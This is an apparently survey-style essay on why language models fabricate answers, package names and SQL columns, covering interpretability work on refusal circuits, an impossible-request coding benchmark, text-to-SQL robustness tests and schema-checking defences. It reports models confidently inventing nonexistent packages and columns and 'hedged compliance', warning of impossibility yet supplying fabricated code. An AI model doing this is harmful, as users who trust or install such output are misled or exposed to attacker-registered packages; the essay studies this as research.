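Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs inside a model that it cannot answer a question. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, the method described earlier for splitting a model's activity into dictionary entries, they found some entries that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the entries for unknown names was active on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", and on the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

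These entries affect how often the model refuses to answer. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity entry to the smaller model's activity raised refusals to almost 100%, and blocking it throughout the network cut them sharply. Adding the known-entity entry reduced refusals only slightly. A later study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), reports that such interventions can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

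Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. By default, a circuit in the model pushes it to respond that it has too little information.
2. A name that the model has learned a lot about, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features.
3. These features inhibit the default, and the model answers.
4. An unknown name, such as Michael Batkin, does not activate them, and the model declines.
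5. Sometimes the model recognises a name but has no other facts about that person. The known-entity features may still switch off the default, and the model makes up something plausible.

Anthropic's researchers could produce the last outcome deliberately. When they activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Michael Batkin plays chess.

The question "When did each employee join?" could go wrong in the same way on a table with no dates. Many personnel databases store employees together with their joining dates. If this familiar pairing affects the model as a famous name does, it would suppress the refusal even though the table lacks the column. The model would then have to name some column, and `hire_date` is a common choice. Nobody has traced this process for column names, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on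 short prompts.

Stopping may be even harder once a query is under way. In another of Anthropic's cases, a trick prompt led Claude to begin a harmful answer, and Claude refused only after finishing a grammatical sentence. A SQL query has no similar stopping point until it is complete.

Familiarity is also a poor guide to what exists. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B about three groups of athletes, with 42 in each. The model refused to answer in all five attempts for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the real but obscure ones and 7 of the well-known ones. When writing SQL, a model that relies on a similar signal might use `hire_date` whether or not the table has that column, and avoid a real column with a cryptic name.

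The closest follow-up to this work is from September 2026. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured which way a model leans just before the first word of its response:

Δ(x) = max_{t∈C} z_t(x) − max_{t∈A} z_t(x)

Here x is the input and z_t is the model's raw score for token t. A is the set of tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Don't know", and C is the set of all other tokens. If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Δ in Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25, so the highest-scoring answering token was about 26 times as probable as the highest-scoring abstaining one.

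The tests covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, Δ was lower for the unanswerable question about 81% of the time on average, so the models do carry information about answerability. But they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the tendency to answer rather than abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. The components that promote answering act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Amplifying the abstaining components barely reduced unwarranted answers, even by a factor of 1,000. But a small separate classifier that used the activity of both groups chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2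 percentage points more often than the model did on its own.

This is good evidence that a network can hold information about answerability that its output doesn't fully use. But some questions in the 27% may not have produced a warning, since the network may have treated them as answerable throughout. The study also doesn't test whether rewards created the imbalance.

The results also differ from Anthropic's. Claude refuses by default and familiarity suppresses the refusal, whereas in these smaller models the tendency to answer builds up first. A garbled question with nothing recognisable in it should therefore lead Claude to refuse, but might well lead the smaller models to write a query.

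### Three objections

One weakness of the view is that a lower bound on errors does not reveal what a model will invent. In the theorem, a query with a made-up `hire_date` and one with a made-up `banana` are both simply errors. A defender could reply that the view is meant to explain why the model writes a query at all. The probability of a particular invention is

Pr(invention | request) = Pr(attempt | request) × Pr(invention | attempt, request)

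Rewards for answering would mostly raise the first factor, and common patterns in the training data would mostly shape the second, so both explanations can hold for much of the evidence. A complete account probably needs both.

A more serious difficulty is that a text-to-SQL model has the list of columns in its prompt, whereas it has no way to work out a stranger's birthday. Kalai and Vempala themselves see no clear statistical argument that a model must hallucinate about a text it has been given, because a program could check the output against that text and discard the mistakes. The bound on unlearnable facts therefore does little to explain off-schema elements.

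The argument about grading still applies, because it doesn't depend on where the information comes from. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a model searches for an answer and finds nothing conclusive. Two of the three benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues used supply the source text in the prompt. One pairs questions with passages that don't answer them, and the other removes a document that the answer requires. These are the closest equivalents here to a schema that lacks the needed column, and the models often leaned towards answering anyway.

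Users may also want the model to guess. Someone who types "Shw salry of all employes" would be annoyed by a refusal, and the model is right to repair the question. The threshold rule can allow for this because the intended meaning is almost certain, so answering is still the better choice even at t = 0.9, whereas a model has little basis for choosing a department from "dept top ???".

The rule fits less well when only part of a request is clear. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedging, omitting details and asking questions. They suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least t. For the garbled request, that might be a list of all employees' salaries, with a note that the part about departments was unclear. Their definition of error also excludes cases where the right answer depends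 on something the user meant but didn't type, as is common with fragments.

### Where the two explanations differ

The training-average view and the reward view lead to different expectations in three tests.

| Test | If output reverts to training averages | If rewards favour an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that a mistake costs 3 points and abstaining costs nothing | little change on requests too damaged to read | more abstentions |
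| Take a clear request for a missing column and garble its most familiar word | more stock columns and filters | more refusals, because less of the request looks familiar |
| Measure the model's activity just before it answers a garbled request | a weak signal overall | a distinct push to abstain, outweighed by the push to answer |

The 2026 SimpleQA study gives some support to the second column of predictions in the first test, since the models abstained more when the stated penalty rose. But its questions were clear and well formed, and a model might respond differently to the penalty when it cannot tell what the user wants.

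Garbling the familiar word is the most useful test, because the two explanations lead to opposite predictions. The response to "Michael Joordan" hints that a misspelling can make a known name register as unknown, but that is one example of internal activity, not a count of refusals. Researchers would need a model that already declines some clean requests for missing columns, since one that never refuses could not show the effect. They would also need to garble the word too badly for the model to correct it.

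## Is it broken wording or a believable falsehood that triggers invention?

The two explanations describe what a model does when it can't work out an answer, but not which defects in a request are most likely to make it invent something. A user may mistype a request for something real, or write clearly but name a column or package that does not exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested 17 language models on both kinds of request, using packages, the libraries of ready-made code that programmers install. The models fabricated code 14% of the time when a request misspelled the name of a real package, and 94% of the time when it gave a plausible name for a JavaScript package that nobody has published.

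The study covers general programming, not SQL, so it is indirect evidence for databases. Text-to-SQL tests measure how much accuracy falls when the wording is damaged, but they don't count invented elements.

### Code errors and code hallucinations

Dasu and colleagues distinguish code errors from code hallucinations. A code error is a mistake in a program that relies only on real things, such as a sorting routine that stops one item too early. A code hallucination introduces something that does not exist or claims something that cannot be true. Their test is whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it is based on. The debugger could fix the sorting routine this way, but not a program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, because that module does not exist and the import would have to be removed.

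In SQL, sorting salaries from lowest to highest when the user wanted the reverse would be a code error, and reading `hire_date` from a table without dates would be a code hallucination. The guessed department number in the earlier example is harder to classify. Every name in that query is real, and a debugger could delete the condition, but the number has no basis in the request. Dasu and colleagues acknowledge borderline cases, such as a real function used for the wrong purpose. They call this an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims that the function does something it doesn't.

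Both kinds of fault show up as failures on ordinary coding tests. Dasu and colleagues therefore used requests that no program can satisfy, so any attempted solution must be ungrounded.

### The benchmark

The 270 handwritten requests span six programming languages, and each has a note explaining why nobody could fulfil it. Some ask for theoretical impossibilities, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name plausible things that do not exist, including packages, compiler flags and language features. The rest include misspelled names of real packages, requests for a library from the wrong language, and classic problems changed so that the textbook answer is wrong.

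Another 91 requests served as controls. Each was an impossible request with the smallest change needed to make it solvable, such as replacing a fictional package with a real one that does the same job. A model that refused every request would do badly on these controls.

The 17 models all have openly available weights and range from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Each answered every request once, producing 6,137 responses in total. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, then judged each response with access to the explanatory note. Under the judging rules, a response counts as a hallucination if it warns that a task is impossible but supplies the code anyway, and as correct if it fixes a misspelled package name and uses the real package.

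To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing its verdicts, then re-examined every disagreement. The judge matched the final labels on 94% of outcomes. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researcher settled the disagreements after seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement was only 67% on how a model behaved when it hallucinated, such as whether it gave a warning, and Dasu and colleagues describe those results as indicative.

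### Obvious flaws and plausible names

The models hallucinated in 54% of responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. The other 15% were grounded answers, such as code with the package name corrected. In 1,547 responses to the controls, the models wrongly refused only once. They hallucinated on 5% of the controls.

The rate for fictional packages was 94% for JavaScript (npm), 87% for Rust, 63% for both Python and Go, and 33% for Java. When asked to use `dotenv-vault-lite`, a fictional npm package for loading settings from a file, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, a list of options and a security tip. In response to the same request, 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. If an attacker has registered the name of a fictional package, anyone who runs the install command could install the attacker's code.

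Larger models did better, but much less so on fictional names than on theoretical impossibilities:

| Model size (parameters) | All impossible requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that don't exist | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or fewer | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

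The groups in this comparison of hallucination rates differ in compression as well as size. The researchers ran the models up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form and the larger ones at full precision. Two OpenAI models with the same training recipe make a cleaner comparison. On plausible but nonexistent things, the version with about 20 billion parameters hallucinated 79% of the time and the one with about 120 billion 80%.

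A theoretical impossibility contradicts textbook material, so a larger model has more chances to learn about it. But the training data contains no record that a particular package was never published, and a fictional name built from ordinary parts, like `dotenv-vault-lite`, looks much like thousands of real ones.

The main exception was MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, which hallucinated on 31% of the requests involving plausible but nonexistent things. It also used up its entire output allowance reasoning on 28 of the 361 requests, eight of them solvable, and gave no answer to those 28. Reasoning before answering does not guarantee fewer hallucinations. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of all the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size.

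Wording affected the hallucination rate even in well-formed requests. Requests that began "For our internal docs, write a short example" led to hallucination 64% of the time, compared with 44% for requests framed as a casual question and 43% for those framed as coming from a learner. The gap is about 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 34. Each request appeared in only one of ten framings, so part of the gap may come from differences between the requests themselves, although the ordering held when the researchers adjusted for the type of request. Bare commands, the framing closest to what people type into a database search box, led to hallucination 58% of the time.

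Of all the hallucinations, 66% were confident fabrications with no warning. Another 19% were what Dasu and colleagues call hedged compliance, in which the response included a warning that something in the request might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but still provided the code. Hedged compliance made up 4% of hallucinations in the two oldest models and 29% in the three models that hallucinated least. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a model first learns to detect a suspect request and only later learns to act on it. This fits the evidence in the previous section that a network can contain a warning signal that doesn't affect its output.

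They also recorded where each fault would show up. In 47% of hallucinations, the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist, so it would fail before running. In 43%, the code uses only real components and runs, but there is a false claim in a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation. These shares depend heavily on the mix of requests in the benchmark. Most hallucinations about nonexistent things (77%) were in code that would fail, while most of those about theoretical impossibilities (80%) were false claims attached to working code.

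### What the gap between 14% and 94% measures

Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with those that look ordinary. Their figures support the claim about compliance better than the claim about refusal. The 86% of responses that avoided fabrication on misspelled names include those that silently corrected the spelling, which a model can do without treating the request as suspicious.

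The two sets of requests also differ in whether they can be repaired, since a misspelled real name is one or two letters away from the correct one and a fictional name has no correct version. The gap may therefore exist because models do well when a repair is available and badly when it isn't, whether or not the flaw is visible. We can't tell from these results how models would handle a heavily garbled request, which might have an obvious flaw and no available repair.

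The 94% is also the highest rate for any group of requests in the benchmark, and it comes from only twelve npm requests. The 14% still looks low next to the 63% for fictional Python packages, but the ratio is four and a half instead of nearly seven. The 14% is also based on few prompts, since no type of request had more than 20 examples. However, Dasu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Twist and colleagues in which misspellings did trigger fabricated imports.

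In these tests, the user supplies the false name and the model elaborates on it, whereas a model writing SQL may introduce the false name itself, such as `hire_date` when the user asked only when people joined. The tested models also had no list of real packages to consult, while a text-to-SQL model normally has the schema in its prompt. The schema should make a false column name easier to notice, so the rates may overstate the problem for databases. The study also didn't test any closed frontier models, and the best of those may behave differently.

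### How a bad word could get into a query

A misspelling in a question can end up in the SQL if the model copies it. The best evidence for such copying comes from Harrasse and colleagues, who corrupted the inputs to their 33-million-parameter model and concluded that it took table names from the schema and column names from the question. They reasoned that if altering a name in one place didn't affect the model's performance, the model was probably not reading the name from there.

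Suppose the schema is `orders(type, date)` and a user types "show me the type and dte from the ordrs table". A model with this habit would write

```sql
SELECT type, dte FROM orders
```

The misspelled table name does no harm, because the model takes the table name from the schema. But the model copies the misspelled column name into the query, which then refers to a column that isn't in the schema. The model didn't really invent this column, since the user typed it. A study that counted every unknown column as a hallucination would confuse copying with invention.

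To block this shortcut, Harrasse and colleagues replaced 80% of the table names and half of the column names in their dataset's questions with synonyms. A question might ask for "date of birth", for example, when the column is `birthday`. The 33-million-parameter model trained on the altered questions produced exactly the right query 93% of the time, compared with 99% for the one trained on matching names. Models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters got above 99% on both versions. So even a very small model can learn to translate names instead of copying them, at least for synonyms like those in its training data.

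The corruption test used one tiny model and synthetic questions, and Harrasse and colleagues describe its outcome without giving error rates. They prepared many more prompts in which a random word replaced a single name, but they used these to find which parts of the network mattered and did not count what ended up in the queries. Whether large models copy misspelled column names such as `dte` is an open question, but a model that can correct the name of a Python package can presumably correct these too.

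### Typos and rewordings in text-to-SQL

*LLM NL2SQL Robustness* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test with recent models. It tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 on text-to-SQL tasks altered in about ten ways. The models coped well with several of the alterations, but corrupting individual characters and rewording questions without changing their meaning both lowered accuracy notably.

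In the traditional setup, where the model sees the question and writes a query straight away, corrupted characters caused a larger drop than rewording. Rewording was the greater difficulty in an agentic setup, where the model can send commands to the database over several turns before answering, possibly because an agent can look up the actual names in the database and match a misspelled word to one of them. A lookup helps less when the user has described a column in unfamiliar terms, since the agent still has to work out which column the user means.

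This is direct evidence that broken wording makes queries worse, even for strong models. But Tu and colleagues measured execution accuracy, which doesn't distinguish an invented column from a missing filter. The typo figures for the clinicians' system described earlier have the same limitation.

Well-formed rewordings can lower accuracy by a comparable amount. Dave and colleagues' SQL2NL method generates new questions from the reference query and the schema. It forbids the generator from using the schema's table and column names, so the model being tested can't succeed by copying them. On these questions, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and smaller models had larger relative losses.

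Accuracy can drop much further when changes target a system's weak points. In *Beyond Static Rules*, Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict which changes might cause a text-to-SQL system to make errors, then alter the question or schema accordingly. They prompted the same model again to check that the correct result had not changed. If the system still answered correctly, the process was repeated, for up to three rounds. Average accuracy across three models fell from 62.5% to 14.8% on BIRD and from 83.7% to 33.5% on Spider.

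Those figures are close to the worst case, so they can't be compared with the effect of an average typo. The method also relies on a language model to judge whether the meaning has survived, though Wang and colleagues checked its judgments against people's. Still, the results show that a model can write a wrong query even when the question has no spelling mistakes and keeps its original meaning.

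### Damage to the schema

In text-to-SQL prompts, damage to the schema seems to hurt performance more than damage to the question. *Dr.Spider* (2023) provides 17 altered test sets based on Spider, of which three change the database, nine reword the question and five change the SQL that the question calls for. Each altered example comes with its original. In *VCoT-SQL* (2026), the best of three systems scored 87.1% on the originals and 78.3% on the altered versions. All three systems' scores dropped most when the database changed, less when the question changed and least when the SQL changed.

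Tests outside SQL show a similar pattern. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) added noise either to users' instructions or to the results that software tools returned. Noisy tool results did more harm across model families. The researchers argue that this is because a model can often repair an unclear instruction with common sense, but can't work out a missing fact about the outside world. A schema is a set of such facts. A model can't work out from general knowledge whether a particular company named its column `hire_date`, `start_dt` or `joined`.

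Models sometimes guess column names they have not seen. *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (2025) looked at cases in which the questions were well formed but an earlier step had left out some of the columns the model needed. The model's queries were right only 15% to 40% of the time, depending on the dataset. Some succeeded because the model used general knowledge, such as a city's airport code, and in rare cases it guessed a missing column's name correctly.

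If some guesses were right, others were presumably wrong, and a wrong guess is an off-schema element. This is the closest SQL equivalent to the fictional packages, because the request is ordinary but the model lacks some of the information it needs. However, the paper gives no count of the wrong guesses, and questions with incomplete schemas may also be harder in other ways.

*EvoSchema* (2026) reports that models trained on databases with changed tables and columns coped better with large changes but slightly worse with the original databases. In one example, the question was about molecules that are not carcinogenic, and a model trained this way left out the condition excluding carcinogenic ones. The query would run and return the wrong rows without any warning, although the error is an omission rather than an invention.

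### Heavier damage to the wording

Most of this evidence concerns text that a person could still read. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) went further, testing typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70% on five tasks, none involving SQL. Performance fell steadily as the rate rose, in larger models too. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen models were almost unaffected at the 10% rate, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points even at 70%. Performance fell more on tasks that required reasoning or generating text, and writing SQL requires both.

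A steady decline in accuracy suggests that each additional typo removes a little more information, with no sharp point at which the model stops understanding. The decline doesn't show what the wrong answers contained. A model that misreads a garbled arithmetic problem may simply solve a different problem.

*Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (2026) describes a SQL test in which researchers gave models a graph of intermediate reasoning steps and damaged a growing number of those steps, but not the user's question. They corrupted the syntax of SQL statements, introduced contradictions, made steps disagree with the schema or deleted them. Performance fell as the damage increased, but in most cases stayed above that of models given no reasoning steps. Because the test mixes several kinds of damage, it can't show how much of the decline came from broken syntax.

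On current evidence, believable falsehoods trigger more invention in general code than small, repairable misspellings do. In SQL, typos reduce accuracy, but it is unclear whether they make models invent more columns or conditions. Questions that break off halfway or are too garbled to reconstruct remain largely untested.

### An experiment that would separate the two

To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary the wording and the content independently on the same schema. With the table `employees(id, name, salary, dept_id)`, the four combinations might look like this:

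| | The table has the answer | The table lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact wording | "List each employee's name and salary" | "List each employee's name and joining date" |
| Broken wording | "lst ech emploee nme slary" | "lst ech emploee nme joinng dte" |

Let r be the share of requests that lead to an invention, with I and B for intact and broken wording, and A and U for answerable and unanswerable content. The effect of broken wording is r_BA − r_IA when the table has the answer and r_BU − r_IU when it doesn't. The difference between them,

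(r_BU − r_IU) − (r_BA − r_IA)

shows whether the defects reinforce each other. A positive result would mean that garbling does more harm when the answer is missing. If garbling instead works as a warning and leads the model to ask what the user meant, the result would be negative.

The figures from Dasu and colleagues roughly fill three of the four positions for packages. Models hallucinated on 5% of the solvable controls, 14% of the misspelled real names and 63% of the fictional Python names. If the two effects simply added up, a misspelled fictional Python name would give 63 + (14 − 5) = 72%. For npm packages the same sum gives 103%, which is impossible, so requests that already fool nearly every model can't reveal whether garbling makes matters worse. The experiment would work best with questions on which models invent something about half the time. (The 5% covers controls of every kind,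 so this is only a rough guide.)

Off-schema and off-question elements need separate counts, because the two defects may affect them differently. A program can find off-schema elements by comparing the names in the query with the schema. It could also check whether each unknown name appears in the question, to separate copied misspellings from inventions. Off-question elements are harder to count because people would have to compare each query with the original question, ideally without knowing which version the model received.

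Refusals and requests for clarification also need their own count. Suppose a model writes 90 queries for 100 intact questions, and 45 of those queries contain an invention. For 100 broken questions, it writes only 60 queries, but 45 again contain an invention. The rate per question is 45% in both cases, but the rate per query rises from 50% to 75%. The broken wording would have made the model answer less often and less reliably, and the rate per question would not show either change.

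The broken versions should also vary in severity, from a single typo to a question cut off before its main condition. If the damage is severe, a reader may be unable to tell whether the table has the answer, and the design's two columns are then no longer distinct. In that case, the model should ask what the user meant in both versions, and any filter or ordering it adds counts as an off-question element.

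None of the studies described here tests all four combinations on one schema. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) comes close to testing the two in which the question is answerable. It compares scores on two versions of the same BIRD questions, one cleaned up and one with the original flaws. The reference queries are corrected in both, so a difference in a model's scores reflects the flaws in the questions rather than mistakes in the answer key. But those flaws are mostly ambiguities, not misspellings or missing words, and the scores again measure accuracy. Neither this comparison nor the package study tests broken wording about something the database doesn't hold, which is the combination that matters most for garbled requests.

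## The view that checking names against the database is enough

A schema lists every table and column in a database, so a program can tell with certainty whether a query refers to one that doesn't exist. The check needs no second language model or judgment about what is plausible. Few other hallucinations are this easy to catch, since nobody has a complete list of true statements to check a biography against. On this view, invented elements in SQL are largely a solved problem, because a system can compare every name with the schema and reject or repair any query that fails.

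The name check uses only the query and the schema, so it catches an invented column such as `hire_date` whether the user typed a well-formed question or a string of fragments. However, the studies in this section all used well-formed questions, so their figures are indirect evidence about malformed input.

### From parsing to a dry run

A full check of output A from the earlier `employees` example would have five steps:

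1. Parse the query. A parser breaks the text into clauses, and anything that violates the grammar of SQL fails here. Output A passes.
2. Resolve the aliases. `FROM employees e` makes `e` a short name for `employees`, so `e.department` means the column `department` in that table.
3. Look up each table and column. `name` and `salary` are in the schema, but `department` and `hire_date` are not. A column has to exist in the table that the query assigns it to, so finding it elsewhere in the database is not enough.
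4. Check the functions and the dialect, because database products differ. `YEAR(x)` works in MySQL but not in SQLite, and Oracle limits the number of rows with `FETCH FIRST` where many others use `LIMIT`.
5. Ask the database for a plan. Most products have a command for this, often called `EXPLAIN`. The database resolves the names and works out how it would run the query, but doesn't run it. (In PostgreSQL, adding the word `ANALYZE` does run it.)

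The steps before the last one are still useful because a database often reports only the first problem it finds, while a separate check can list all of them along with the valid names.

A database can also accept columns that don't exist. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, found that SQLite, which they used for Spider and BIRD, can treat an unknown name in quotation marks as text. If a subquery uses an unknown column, SQLite looks for it in the surrounding query. In one case, a model wrote a subquery that looked for `disp_id` in a table of clients, which has no such column. SQLite found a `disp_id` in the outer query's table of cards, the condition became true for every row, and the query ran. A dry run would miss this too, because it resolves names the same way. A stricter checker could flag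 every column borrowed from an outer query, but some of those are legitimate.

### Restricting what the model can write

The same list of names can also prevent inventions while the model is writing. *Guiding Large Language Models to Generate Computer-Parsable Content* (2024) traces this approach to PICARD, the parser described earlier. At each step, a program works out which tokens could validly come next and removes the rest:

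P′(y) = P(y)·v(y) / Σ_z P(z)·v(z)

Here P(y) is the model's probability for token y, v(y) is 1 if the token is valid and 0 if it isn't, and P′(y) is the probability after the removal. With this restriction, Scholak and colleagues raised fine-tuned models from middling performance to the best at the time on Spider and on CoSQL, a conversational benchmark.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) summarise later work in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*. The SynCode method removed 96% of syntax errors by blocking tokens that would break a grammar. IterGen, which can also go back and rewrite, added rules about meaning and improved on grammar rules alone by 18.5% on average. They also cite Tam and colleagues (2024), who found that strict format restrictions can weaken a model's reasoning.

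Current work extends the method to diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Two examples are *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) and *DConstrain* (2026). Here a program can't simply check what may come next, because the earlier text may still have gaps.

A grammar alone would allow `hire_date`, which is a perfectly good name for a column. To block it, the restriction has to include the schema. Suppose a model has written `ORDER BY e.` and gives the possible next names these probabilities (the figures are invented, and each name is treated as a single token):

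| Next name | Before the restriction | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| `hire_date` | 80% | removed |
| `id` | 10% | 50% |
| `salary` | 6% | 30% |
| `dept_id` | 3% | 15% |
| `name` | 1% | 5% |

The query now sorts employees by their ID numbers. Without the restriction, it would have failed and the user would have known that something was wrong. With the restriction, the query runs using a column that exists but doesn't fit the question, an error no name check can find. A safer design would monitor how much probability the restriction removes, and stop to ask the user when most of the probability was on names that don't exist.

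### The Hallucination Index

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, turn the name check into a score. Their Hallucination Index is the share of unique alias.column references in a query that are absent from the schema:

Hidx = (unique alias.column references absent from the schema) / (all unique alias.column references)

Output A contains four such references: `e.name`, `e.salary`, `e.department` and `e.hire_date`. The last two don't exist, so its index is 2/4 = 0.5. Output B contains `e.name`, `e.salary` and `e.dept_id`, all of which exist, so its index is 0 even though the model made up the department number.

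The index depends on how a query is written. If output A had used plain column names, such as `department` without the `e.`, it would contain no alias.column references. The formula would then give 0/0, and the check would flag nothing. The check also skips names defined inside subqueries, a limitation Mishra and colleagues acknowledge.

In the SAL system, a program reads the current schema from an Oracle database, selects the tables that seem relevant to the question and puts their columns in the prompt. After the model writes a query, the program checks each reference against the schema and corrects predictable mistakes. For example, it changes `O.ORDERDATE` to `O.O_ORDERDATE` because Oracle's copy of the table prefixes its column names. For other mistakes, it sends the model a list of the invalid names and the valid alternatives, up to twice. One of the correction rules accepts any column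 that ends in the name the model wrote. In a table with both `order_date` and `ship_date`, a reference to `o.date` would match both, so the correction would be a guess.

Mishra and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 500 questions about TPC-H, a standard supply-chain dataset with eight tables. They ran every query the model wrote on a live Oracle database and compared the results with those of reference queries.

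| What the model received | Queries that ran | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 12 | 11 |
| The question and a handwritten schema description | 475 | 310 |
| SAL, first version | 475 | 292 |
| SAL, second version | 487 | 313 |

The paper's 97.6% failure rate comes from the first row and applies only to queries written without schema grounding, meaning the model had no list of the tables and columns. The model had to guess the names, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a model invents columns when given the schema. In a sample of 50 of these failures, 41 involved a table or column that didn't exist, such as `ORDERS_SUMMARY`.

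Most of the improvement came from showing the model the schema. The handwritten description did about as well as the second version of SAL, and the gap of three correct answers is well within chance. The name check still helped somewhat, since 37 of SAL's correct answers came after a rewrite or a retry. Only 13 of SAL's queries failed to run. Mishra and colleagues traced these failures to problems such as misused Oracle features and misplaced conditions, and found no ordinary invented columns among them.

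Another 174 queries ran and returned the wrong answer. The researchers estimated that 60–70% of these grouped or totalled the data wrongly, and that the rest joined tables incorrectly or dropped or reversed a condition. The system also told the model when its result differed from the reference answer and asked it to try again, but the retry fixed none of the 174.

The study covers one model and one small schema. The same team wrote the questions and the keyword lists that SAL uses to select tables, so SAL may do worse on an unfamiliar database.

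### How many errors are invented names?

Rumiantsau and Fokeev call schema linking the main bottleneck in text-to-SQL, citing a finding that schema errors cause more than 80% of execution failures. The figure comes from Shen and colleagues, who examined 4,602 queries marked incorrect on Spider and BIRD. Four text-to-SQL systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o generated the queries. Sorting the errors by hand took about 840 person-hours.

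Schema errors did cause 81.2% of the failures to run, with syntax errors causing the rest. But most wrong queries run. Adding up the counts in the paper gives this breakdown of all the errors:

| Kind of error | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 73 | 2.0% | calling a function that SQLite lacks |
| Schema | 316 | 8.6% | reading a column from a table that doesn't have it |
| Logic | 75 | 2.1% | dividing two whole numbers and losing the decimals |
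| Convention | 485 | 13.3% | searching for `'legal'` where the database stores `'Legal'` |
| Semantic | 1,129 | 30.9% | returning the highest view count when the question asked for a name |
| Other | 1,577 | 43.1% | mostly queries that would need a complete rewrite |

Only 67 of the schema errors, or 1.8% of all errors, involved a wholly invented name. The largest group, with 176 errors, attached a real column to the wrong table. Schema errors were rarer still with GPT-4o, the stronger model. They made up 15 of the 640 errors in its queries, and only two of those were invented names. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the share may have fallen further.

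These figures undermine the assumption that most inventions have names missing from the schema. They don't mean that models rarely invent things, because semantic errors include unneeded conditions and tables, which would count as off-question elements.

Shen and colleagues also built a detector called MapleDoctor. When SQLite reports "no such column", MapleDoctor checks whether the column belongs to another table, whether the query ignored an alias, or whether the name exists nowhere. In their main tests, it identified 877 syntax and schema errors with no false alarms. The lack of false alarms was almost guaranteed, because those queries had already failed to run in the database.

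Once the rules go beyond names, their results are no longer certain. MapleDoctor also looks for values that don't fit a column, and this rule found 391 real errors but raised 86 false alarms. Other rules cover comparisons between unrelated columns and suspicious empty results. Together, all its rules caught 1,416 of 3,771 wrong queries, or about 38%, and wrongly flagged 265 others.

Repair can also introduce errors. MapleDoctor corrected 727 wrong queries but broke 75 correct ones. In 72 of those 75 cases, a language model's rewrite broke the query, and three of the broken queries contained newly invented tables or columns. A system that uses a model for repairs should therefore check the names again afterwards.

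### Valid names, wrong answers

More recent models still get many questions wrong when they have the complete schema. Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all leading models in early 2026, on 100 questions about a retail database with 25 tables. Each model had one attempt at every question with the full schema in the prompt, and another with both the schema and a document of about 2,200 tokens explaining what the data meant. The document, written by an analyst, was a simple form of what the industry calls a semantic layer. It explained, for instance, how to calculate a return rate and which table to use for "sales".

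| Model | Correct with the schema only | Correct with the schema and the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

These percentages cover 99 questions, because one reference query used too much memory to run. The gain was statistically significant for every model, but the differences between models were not.

Many of the errors that the document prevented involved only real tables and columns, so a name check would not have caught them. One table held a daily count of the stock in each store, and the models often added the counts for every day together, giving totals about a thousand times too high. For questions about the "last quarter", the models counted back from today's date and found nothing, because the data ended in 2009.

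The comparison is well controlled, since only the document changed between conditions. But Rumiantsau and Fokeev both work at Cube, a company that offers semantic layers, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test. The document's author also knew the dataset, though not the final wording of the questions. The researchers didn't count invented names separately, so their results can't show how many of the remaining errors a name check would catch.

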